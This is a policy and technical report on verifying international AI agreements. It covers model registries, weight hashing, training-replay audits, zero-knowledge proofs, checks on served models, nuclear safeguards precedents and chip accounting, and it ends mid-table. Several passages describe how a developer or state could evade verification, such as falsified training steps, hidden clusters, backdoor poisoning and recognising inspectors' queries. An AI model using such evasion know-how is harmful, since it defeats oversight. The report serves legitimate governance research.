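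Das and colleagues read the entries with a framework for studying how officials, office procedures and algorithms interact in public services. They found that 86% of the systems served internal purposes and that the register systematically obscured the human judgement, staff training and handling of uncertainty needed to run them. A reader might learn that a system sorts applications without learning whether an employee can overrule it. The researchers argue that this makes AI look like a reliable tool when it may be part of a decision that someone would want to challenge.

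Departments could have filled in every field truthfully and still produced the same result, because readers learn only what the form covers. The summaries of test results that American developers publish could have a similar weakness, because developers do not have to state how much computation testers allowed the model per answer.

In the Canadian study, Das and colleagues examined what the register contained but did not audit the systems themselves. They therefore could not tell whether the entries were accurate or whether departments had left any systems out, and an international verifier would need to know both.

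### Whether a foreign government could use the records

A government could check another country's compliance by asking that country to share its files, but current law makes this difficult. California law allows officials to pass incident reports to state bodies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's act allows officials to share their reports with "other governmental entities", but does not define the phrase.

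Alternatively, a government can require foreign companies to file with it directly as a condition of selling in its market. The EU already does this through its AI Office, which regulates foreign companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese companies that received its requests. American states could do the same to Chinese developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three state laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever local users have access to a model. This approach does not depend on the other government's honesty, but it fails if a developer does not offer a model abroad.

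The table shows what would prevent a foreign government from using each regime's records to verify three possible obligations.

| Regime | Ceiling on compute | Tests before deployment | Pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk models | The compute figure is the developer's own, and the AI Office has no duty to share it | Developers choose many of the tests | Notice covers only models bound for the EU market |
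| EU, high-risk database | No field for compute | Entries describe a use and need not identify the underlying model | Entries come after training |
| China | No compute threshold, and no such field in the published rules | Only the regulator sees the full assessment | Filing follows the launch of a public service |
| California | Reports show that a model passed 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much | Developers choose the tests and publish only summaries | No notice is due before training |
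| New York | As in California | As in California | One registration covers any number of runs |
| Illinois | As in California | Audits begin in 2028 and concern the company's compliance with state law | No notice is due for each run |
| Executive Order 14409 | The trigger is cyber capability, not compute | The test is secret and participation is voluntary | It covers models close to release |

The EU could get closest to verifying a limit on training compute. It could ask how much compute was used to train every model sold in Europe, and if a reply was inadequate, the AI Office could examine the model itself. But testing a finished model does not reveal how many operations went into training it, so officials would still depend on the developer's number. They would also need authority to use that number for a treaty, because the AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose.

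The American release reports could help verify a limit of 10²⁶ operations, since any developer that published a report for a model because it was a frontier model would be admitting that it had exceeded the limit. They would not help with a limit of 10²⁷, because a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and one trained with 2 × 10²⁷ would have identical entries. California and New York could fix this by adding a field for the number of training operations, which developers could fill in easily because they already have to estimate it to know whether the law applies to them.

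If an agreement required models to be tested, the federal process would be useful because government officials examine the model themselves. But a rival state would gain little from this while the test remained secret, because it could not judge what a pass meant. The Illinois law is a more practical starting point. Once its auditors begin work, legislators could ask them to confirm that each model had been through an internationally agreed set of tests, and the redacted report could include the answer. However, none of these laws requires a fingerprint of the model, so the report could not show that the copy in service was the one tested.

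A pause is the hardest obligation to verify with these records. New York's registration comes before development but does not cover individual training runs, and most of the other filings come at or after release. The reports of planned training and large clusters under the 2023 US executive order would have been more useful, although they went only to the US government.

All of these laws also leave out much government activity. California and New York exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, the EU exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and China's filings cover services offered to the public. A state could train a secret model in its own laboratories during a pause without the model appearing in any of these registers.

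## Whether an entry can be matched to the real model

No current registration law links an entry to a particular file of weights, so an inspector who found a model in a data centre could not tell which entry described it. An entry written for verification would contain four claims: that the weights being inspected are the registered ones, that the developer trained them as stated, that they achieved the stated score on a test, and that the developer uses the same weights to serve users. Developers will not give their weights to a rival state, so inspectors need checks that work without a copy of the weights.

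Decades-old methods can identify the weights. The other three claims are much harder to check, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A developer can tie a registry entry to specific weights by depositing their fingerprint, a short code that a hash function calculates from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Computers store the letters b and c as 01100010 and 01100011, which differ only in the last bit. The SHA-256 hash of b begins 3e23e816, while that of c begins 2e7d2c03, and the remaining digits differ just as much. The function works through a file in small blocks and scrambles each block together with the result so far, so changing one bit affects everything after it and flips, on average, half the bits of the final code.

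Months after the deposit, an inspector could visit a data centre and pick a machine. A device that both sides trust would read the weights from that machine, calculate their hash and display only the hash, so the inspector could compare it with the registry without seeing the weights. Reading two terabytes at five gigabytes per second would take less than seven minutes. The trusted device is needed because a machine that the developer had programmed could display the registered hash without reading the weights.

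Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but a hash doesn't indicate what the model does. The hash of a model that can design a pathogen looks as random as the hash of a spell checker. A developer can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by giving it new instructions, removing a filter or connecting it to more powerful tools. The registry would therefore need to describe the surrounding software alongside the test results.

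Developers can also arrange hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets an inspector check part of a file without reading the rest. The developer cuts the file into pieces and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until only one hash remains, and deposits that hash. A two-terabyte file cut into one-megabyte pieces would need 21 rounds of pairing. To show that a piece belongs to the file, the developer supplies the piece and 21 other hashes, from which the inspector can recalculate the deposited one. Many of the checks on training and on served answers use this method.

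### Committing to a short secret

Nobody can guess a file of weights from its hash, but guessing a parameter count is much easier. Suppose a developer wants to commit to its parameter count in the registry now and reveal it only in a dispute. If it deposits the hash of the number alone, a rival who expects a count below 10¹³ can hash every whole number up to that limit and look for a match. At a billion hashes per second, this would take less than three hours.

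The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

commitment = hash(parameter count, salt)

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, use 256-bit salts in a system for auditing the fine-tuning of language models. A rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ salts for every possible count. The developer opens the commitment by revealing the count and the salt, and anyone can then recalculate the hash. The developer cannot switch to another count then, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second count and salt with the same hash.

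Salting the hash of a model's weights would make the registry less useful. An official who found a stolen copy of the weights could no longer just hash the file and look it up, but would first need the salt from the developer.

A commitment stops a developer from changing what it reported, but the original report may have been false. An inspector can check a reported parameter count against the registered file, because the file's size depends on that count. The file contains no equally direct record of how the developer trained the model.

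### Why large computations do not repeat exactly

Most ways of checking a training record involve repeating part of the work. The same program, data and starting weights often produce a different result when run again, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of the calculations affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of processing units, and different chips split them differently, so they can get different totals from the same numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons that results differ between chips. For example, some chips treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero,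 and different chips draw different random numbers from the same starting value.

These differences are tiny, but they spread through the weights because training feeds each result into the next calculation. If an honest rerun produces weights that differ from the original by even a single bit, the hashes will not match.

An inspector could accept any result within an agreed margin. The margin would have to be wide enough to allow for rounding differences, and Xia and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer could use it to shift a model a little at a time. Fixing the order of every sum would instead make the computation repeat exactly, but this slows the chips down.

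How much this slows training depends partly on how different the machines may be. Xia and colleagues required the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. Their complete system slowed the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts, and nearly all of the delay came from forcing exact repetition. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wanted the results to match across Nvidia chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. Their training ran about five times slower than an optimised conventional version.

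### Re-running samples of the training

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep records of training so that inspectors could later repeat parts of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the basic method. The developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records which data it used between snapshots. An inspector later loads one snapshot, repeats the training on the recorded data, and checks whether the result agrees with the next snapshot. Since both sides have secrets to protect, Shavit suggested doing this on a neutral computing cluster that both trust.

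The developer must commit to the whole record before it learns which parts the inspector will choose. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for those parts alone. The snapshots must also contain more than the weights. Xia and colleagues save the training program's running averages, the state of its random number generator and its position in the data, because training rerun without any one of these may diverge from the original.

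Their main experiment was a fine-tuning run of 100 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each step made one adjustment to a small set of weights added to the model. The researchers planted three violations: a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of the size of an adjustment at step 35, and a skipped adjustment at step 51. After the trainer had sealed its records, the audit program chose ten steps at random. It accepted seven and then caught the violation at step 35, where the trainer had reported a change of zero but repeating the step gave 0.085. Checks aimed directly at the other two violations also caught them, and an honest run passed.

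The audit stopped at the first failure but still took 145 seconds, about 40% of the 363 seconds that training took. That share would be smaller for a long run, because the number of samples needed depends on the proportion of false steps and hardly at all on the length of the run. If 1% of the steps are false, 299 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one false step, whether the run has 30,000 steps or three million.

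Rare violations are much harder to catch. If only ten steps in 100,000 are false, the same 299 samples have a 3% chance of including one. This matters because someone can plant a backdoor in a model with only a few pieces of data, as Donaghy and colleagues point out. A single false step could also hide a great deal of extra training if the developer replaced the weights at that point with others it had trained elsewhere.

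Auditors can improve their chances of finding a false step by concentrating on steps where the model changed unusually. Xia and colleagues tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking enough samples for each method to have at least a 90% chance of selecting a false step. When the trainer had made some adjustments too large, this approach cut the audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the trainer had skipped adjustments, the audit took 38% longer because those steps did not stand out in the records.

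Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the overhead of recording. Their system links each training step to the next with a compact summary of the weights, and repeats about 1% of the steps during training. They tested it on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. It almost always detected data tampering on a scale that earlier research suggests is enough to corrupt a model. On the largest model, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

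Liu and Sharma also compared their method with one that needs less computation, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published in 2023. Language models briefly perform unusually well on examples they have just been trained on, so a snapshot of the model should do better on the data that the developer says it has just used. This test can confirm that the model was trained on the declared data, but Liu and Sharma found that it could not reliably detect additional, undeclared data. Their own practical system has a different weakness for an international agreement. It relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machines, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter what the program does, but a state might well be able to.

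Donaghy and colleagues made a complete training run exactly repeatable. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 28 days. They recorded a hash after each of the 80,957 steps and published the data, the code and regular snapshots, so that anyone can repeat any step and compare the result. A single H100 working at the same rate would need about 22 minutes for a typical step and more than three and a half years for the whole run. The researchers therefore want many volunteers to check different steps.

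By the usual estimate, this run took 6 × 1.61 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one 26,000th of a run at 10²⁶. No developer would accept a frontier run that was five times slower, so inspectors would probably have to use the same type of chip as the developer and accept the smaller delay. They would also need a substantial cluster, since repeating 1% of the run in the earlier example (30,000 chips for 116 days) would occupy 300 chips for the same period.

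Recognising code and data designed to pass a partial repetition of the training is an unsolved problem for all such checks, according to Baker and colleagues. Even a perfect repetition would verify only the training that the developer recorded.

### Whether one model derives from another

A developer might start from an existing model and register the result as new, which would leave the earlier training out of its declared compute. If the developer kept a full training record, an inspector could check where the training began. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, and if the developer generates them from an agreed seed, the inspector can generate the same ones.

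Without such a record, inspectors would have to compare the finished models. If two developers start training from separate random numbers, their models' weights should be no more alike than chance would produce. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps most of its parent's weights almost unchanged. A statistical test measures how similar the weights are and estimates how often unrelated models would be as similar. Because a developer can rearrange a network's weights without changing its answers, the test also has to look for the same patterns in a different order.

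Liu and Sharma cite two 2025 papers on this subject. Zhu and colleagues developed tests of whether language models are independent of each other. Kuditipudi and colleagues worked on identifying a model's origin from the outside, using the traces that the order of its training data leaves in the model.

A strong resemblance would be good evidence that two models are related, but it would not show which came first. Dated hashes in the registry could help establish the order. A lack of resemblance is much weaker evidence that the models are unrelated, because a distilled model can start from random weights and need not resemble its teacher.

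### Attestation by secure chips

A secure chip can give an inspector a signed statement of which software and model it is running. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it, and later does the same with the model. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The number shows the inspector that the statement is not a copy of an old one. Scher and Thiergart note that some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode of this kind, sold as Confidential Computing.

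Attestation could support two of the four claims by tying the test result and the model in service to the registered hash. Before a test, both sides would have to approve the software. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown how the parties to a test can inspect its code together, according to Lawfare.

The inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and the chip's ability to keep secrets from someone who measures its power use or timing. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign false statements with it. China would also have to trust an American manufacturer about American data centres, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

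Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips could eventually leave less room for error than any other method of checking declared work. They also warn that states might have to replace chips with inadequate security. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that designing, testing and installing special chips for verification would take six to ten years. Their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, is meant to avoid the need for such chips.

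### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A zero-knowledge proof lets the inspector rely on mathematics instead of a chip. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model on a test question, and produces a proof that the committed weights gave this answer. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs are practical for the inspector because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. A model's computation is mostly multiplication of large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying A by B takes about 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. The inspector can instead choose a column of random numbers, r, and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. This takes about 6 × 4,096² ≈ 10⁸ operations, over a thousand times fewer. If any number in C is wrong and the numbers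 in r are chosen from a large enough range, the two results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random tests to the whole computation while keeping the matrices hidden.

Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, and about two seconds to check the proof. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for AI services, zkLLM can produce each proof in under 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

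Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) describes one that handled a 32-billion-parameter model 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a faster chip and the system does not yet hide the weights. Another system, FlashProve, hides the weights and, according to *Sable*, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token.

At that rate, a developer could prove the results of a fairly large test. For 1,000 questions that need 1,000 tokens each, and a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, the proof would take 10¹¹ × 10⁶ × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² = 56,000 seconds, or under 16 hours on one chip, if proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters and tokens. At zkLLM's rate it would take about 35 days. Either would be a small expense for a frontier developer.

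In tests of dangerous capabilities, an AI agent may work on a task for hours, using a web browser and other programs, so the proof would have to cover far more tokens. It also would not show that the results from those programs were genuine. Song notes that most of these systems produce proofs for a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. This version sometimes gives a different answer from the real model, and an honest developer then cannot prove what its model produced.

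*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a simpler test, in which the developer proves that its committed weights achieve a stated score on particular texts. The score is the measure of error used in training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that an auditor can choose the texts, and that the computation needed for the proof does not depend on how many training steps came before. Inspectors would learn how well the model predicts text, which is a rough guide to its general ability, but not how the developer trained it or whether it can help to make a weapon.

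Proving the training itself is much harder. Another survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), explains that training lasts a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and the process often involves random choices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model. They also cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the run itself.

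One proposed scheme would require proof for only random samples of a training run. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of its data, its starting weights and the model's design. During training, it would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, while a separate device recorded the traffic between machines. An auditor would then choose moments in the run, and the developer would prove that it had done the declared work at those moments.

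The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run and that a working prototype could be ready in about three years. Nobody has built one yet, and the researchers list 13 unsolved problems. The design also leaves out sparse models and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward that now accounts for much of what frontier models can do.

### Whether users are served the registered model

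Comparing hashes on randomly chosen machines works only if inspectors can trust the devices that report them. Checking the answers that users receive gives separate evidence.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that works today for models with published weights. The checker asks the provider's model a question with random sampling turned off, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, and then runs the same question on a trusted copy. Rounding may occasionally change the pick when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a different model's picks will differ from the copy's repeatedly. The researchers tried this on outside companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The provider does not have to change anything or do extra work.

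If the model is secret, the trusted copy would have to be kept somewhere both sides control. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording the data that moves through a data centre's network and committing to the records. Inspectors would then re-run random samples on computers with no outside connection. The paper treats zero-knowledge proofs as a later alternative, if they improve enough. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could then use this record to sample answers given to real customers, so the developer would gain nothing by recognising the inspectors' questions and answering only those honestly.

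Customers can run statistical tests without the provider's help. In one method, called model equality testing, a customer collects several answers to each of a set of questions and compares them with answers from the genuine model. *From Models to Services* reports that, with an average of ten answers per question, the method detected a range of changes to the model with a median success rate of 77.4%. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from answers only one token long and limits each check to a few hundred tokens.

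Both methods need a trustworthy source of genuine answers. A registry could provide one if inspectors collected a large set of answers when the developer deposited the model's hash, and kept the questions secret so that the provider could not recognise them later.

A provider can also prove small parts of each answer's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a system in which the provider commits to a full record of the computation, then reveals one randomly chosen path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. However, the checker sees the weights along the chosen path, so each check reveals a little of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model, but its evidence comes from a single run.

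Song's system is meant for secret models running at normal speed. It records the computation as it happens, then proves random samples of it without revealing the weights. It checks each operation separately so that small rounding errors do not build up. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest computation.

Its guarantee is still fairly weak. At the standard setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 6.6 times as many samples and increase the work roughly in proportion. Song, an independent researcher, demonstrated the hidden-weight proof on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it took 450 seconds. That is too slow to cover every answer from a popular service, but a registry would need proofs only for a random sample.

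### What could be used at frontier scale

| Claim | Check | What must be trusted | Readiness at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the registered weights | Recalculate the hash on site | The hash function and the device that reads the file | Usable now, if inspectors have access and an agreed device |
| They were trained as stated | Repeat random samples of the recorded training | The inspectors' cluster, and that the developer committed to the record before the samples were chosen | Shown on full training of models up to 2 billion parameters and fine-tuning up to 14 billion |
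| They were trained as stated | Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps | The cryptography and the device that records network traffic | A design only; Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate three years to a prototype |
| They do not derive from an undeclared model | Statistical comparison of weights | That inspectors have the right models to compare | A research method that can miss models trained on another's answers |
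| They scored as stated on a test | Run the test on a secure chip | The chip's manufacturer and the approved test software | Basic features exist, but may not withstand a determined state |
| They scored as stated on a test | Zero-knowledge proof of the answers | The cryptography, and that the proved version matches the real model | Plausible for short questions; unproven for long tasks with tools |
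| They are what users are served | Attestation from randomly chosen machines | The chip's manufacturer | As for tests on secure chips |
| They are what users are served | Re-run sampled answers on a trusted copy | The copy, and the record of what was served | Works now for open models; secret ones need a secured facility |
| They are what users are served | Statistical comparison of answers | The source of genuine answers | Usable now as a warning sign, with a substantial error rate |

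## Whether unregistered models can be found

Hashes, repeated training and zero-knowledge proofs all start from a registry entry, so an inspector cannot use them to find an unregistered model. To check that a state has declared every model, an inspector needs evidence from the whole country, including places where the state says there is nothing to inspect.

IAEA nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they had to work out whether North Korea, Iraq and South Africa had left anything out of their declarations of nuclear material.

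### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until April 1992. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that before North Korea filed its first declaration that May, the IAEA officially knew of only a small research reactor and an experimental assembly. The declaration added a larger working reactor, two more under construction, a fuel factory and a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel.

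North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said that this was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could test this account because nuclear material carries traces of its history. The mix of plutonium isotopes in fuel changes the longer the fuel stays in a reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the waste nor the declared history of the fuel. Fischer writes that the analyses showed several operations, so North Korea must have separated more plutonium than it had declared. The analyses could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

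The IAEA asked to take samples at two sites where it believed North Korea stored nuclear waste. American satellite images showed both sites, but North Korea's declaration listed neither. North Korea refused because the sites were military and because the IAEA was using information from another country. In April 1993 the agency's board found that North Korea had breached its agreement and that the agency could not rule out the diversion of material to weapons. At the end of 1995, the IAEA still could not verify that the declaration was complete.

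The declaration helped inspectors because it was specific enough for laboratory results to contradict it. A registry entry can be just as specific, but a model's weights contain no comparable trace of how much computing was used to train them. Inspectors would have to get contradictory evidence from the chips, the power supply, the operator's records or the staff.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

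Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme went unnoticed for a decade, although the country had an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, explains in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that inspectors were then expected only to verify what states had declared. Governments assumed that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep their promises. Most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at a single research centre.

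After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site, person or document in Iraq. Iraq's early declarations still revealed little. A revised list from that spring left out every site built specifically for its secret nuclear programme. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme through unannounced visits, analysis of particles wiped from surfaces, research into Iraq's foreign purchases, and intelligence from other governments.

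In August 1995 the general who had supervised the weapons programmes left Iraq. Iraq expected him to talk, so it made further declarations and handed over large quantities of documents. These late declarations were valuable because inspectors already understood Iraq's record-keeping well enough to test them, notice which reports were missing, and insist on seeing those reports.

Governments later made the opposite error about Iraq. While inspectors were absent from December 1998 until November 2002, governments relied on satellite images, defectors and reports of attempted purchases. Baute writes that the images were far from sufficient to show whether nuclear work was taking place, and that defectors could embellish or invent stories nobody could check. By March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The American-led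 search after the invasion did not contradict this finding.

### South Africa's old records

The IAEA's check of South Africa's nuclear declaration is the closest precedent for what AI inspectors would have to do. South Africa signed an inspection agreement in September 1991 and filed its declaration the following month. An IAEA team then set out to verify that the declaration was complete, and described its work in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

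The team compared the uranium that had entered the country's two enrichment plants with what had come out. Enrichment concentrates the isotope uranium-235 in one part of the material and leaves the rest depleted. Together, the two parts should contain as much uranium-235 as the original feed, but the figures did not balance at either plant. At the older plant, which had made weapons-grade uranium, managers had never measured the depleted uranium carefully because it was worth little. The discrepancy could therefore reflect poor measurement or missing bomb material.

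The team then checked the older plant's operating records, including its electricity consumption since 1980 and the hours when its equipment had been available. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. They were consistent with the declared production over the plant's whole life. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the team examined many thousands of records and substantially reduced the discrepancy, and that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

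In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had once built nuclear weapons. It had completed six devices and the core of a seventh, then dismantled them all. South Africa's declaration of nuclear material was still complete, because the country had melted down the weapons uranium and returned it to its atomic energy corporation before its safeguards agreement took effect. Similarly, if a model registry covered only existing models, a state could delete one before the registry opened and still file a complete list.

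South Africa wanted nuclear inspectors to believe it and let them visit every site they asked to see. Their work still took nearly two years and depended on records that the country could lawfully have destroyed. An AI agreement could require operators to start logging chip and electricity use now, and to keep the logs for much longer than five years.

### The powers inspectors gained

The IAEA's guide *Additional Protocol* explains that, before the agency reformed its inspections, it verified declared nuclear material well but was not well equipped to find undeclared work. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement, also called the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors information about and access to every stage of a state's nuclear industry, from mines to waste. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* adds that states must report the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and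 that inspectors may take environmental samples outside declared sites.

An AI agreement could similarly require states to report the manufacture and sale of chips, and allow inspectors to visit undeclared buildings.

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA stronger powers, but they produce results slowly. In 2024 the protocol was in force in 137 states that had also placed all their nuclear material under inspection. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. A 2026 statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, still lists 75 states in the first group, with 63 others being evaluated.

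### Adding up the computing

In compute accounting, an inspector estimates how many operations a state's known chips could have performed, subtracts the operations the state has declared, and asks the state to explain the difference. The check on South Africa's enrichment plant was similar.

Suppose a state has 50,000 registered chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the inspector assumes that they average 40% of their top speed, a figure known as utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they could perform:

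50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the registered training runs total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3.6 × 10²⁵ is unexplained. That would be enough for an undeclared model well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation:

| Actual average utilisation | Work the chips could have done (FLOP) | Unexplained work (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
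| 31% | 1.21 × 10²⁶ | Almost none |
| 35% | 1.36 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 1.75 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.94 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 × 10²⁵ |

If the chips ran at 31% utilisation, the state's declarations account for all the computation they could have done. If they ran at 50%, the unexplained computation is twice what the inspector first calculated. Each percentage point of utilisation represents 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly enough to train DeepSeek-R1. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to know the utilisation to within about 2.6 percentage points.

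The same percentage error is more serious with a larger stock of chips. For a million of these chips over a year, one percentage point is about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could reduce the error by doing the calculation separately for each cluster and each week, but small discrepancies at many sites could still add up to a large training run.

A real gap may also have an innocent cause. Operators use chips to run models for users as well as to train them, and running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. If the chips in the example also served a model with 10¹¹ active weights, two trillion tokens a day would account for the entire 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A registry that records only training would omit this work, so inspectors would need the operator's log too. Repeated calculations could also explain the gap if they added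 30% to the registered work.

Scher and Thiergart describe a version that counts chip-hours. The 50,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the registered runs use about 83 million of these, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 7 million. The operator would therefore have to explain at least 18 million of the remaining 25 million to show that too few were left for a violation. This is easier than accounting for every hour, but it still depends on a sound estimate of how fast the chips worked.

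### Measuring what the chips did

An inspector can measure utilisation by running a sample of the declared training on the same type of chip and timing it. If the sample reaches 31% of top speed, the gap in the example disappears, and if it reaches 40%, the gap remains. But the operator's software may be slower than necessary, so inspectors would need an independent estimate of the highest speed the work could reach on that cluster and the power it would draw. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an open research problem.

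Power meters are the least intrusive source of evidence. They show when chips were idle, which narrows the range of possible utilisation, but different kinds of work can draw the same power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify the work if a state were trying to mislead the inspectors. They think it might be possible if inspectors briefly had access to the code and could learn what power readings the declared work produces.

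Network taps provide more detail by copying the data passing between chips. Inspectors could check whether this traffic fits the declared work, but they would need to analyse it somewhere secure because it could contain a developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues think that taps could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around them.

A state could also make some of its chips unsuitable for large training runs, so that inspectors would have less to account for. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but very slow connections to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers questions, because each token of text takes only a few bytes to send. Groups training a model together usually have to exchange updates to all its weights, which comes to 200 gigabytes for a model with 10¹¹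 weights at two bytes each. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to see any code. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this safeguard.

### Tracking chips

Compute accounting covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers can also increasingly train one model across several sites. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply chain is easier to monitor.

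Inspectors would start with manufacturers' production and sales records, then look for the chips. If the records showed a million chips sold to buyers in one country and inspectors found 970,000, 30,000 would be missing. Some might have broken or been moved abroad. But at 40% utilisation, 30,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 97 days, so inspectors could not dismiss the shortfall as a clerical error.

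Inspectors could install cameras to show that declared chips stayed where they were. Servers at known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Like attestation, this method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart expect it to need new chips or an additional processor beside each existing one.

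Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note, so buyers in those countries have a reason to use intermediaries. The manufacturer may then have a correct record of the first sale but not know who owns the chip now. Chips sold before tracking began create a similar problem, because any records of their resale may be private.

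Even a small error in the chip count could matter. At 40% utilisation, about 7,900 of the chips in the example could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. In a country with a million chips, the count would have to be more than 99% complete to rule out that many uncounted chips.

### How large a hidden cluster would be

A lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller sites. The table assumes the same chips at the same utilisation, with each chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by servers and cooling.

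| Limit on training compute | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Power needed |
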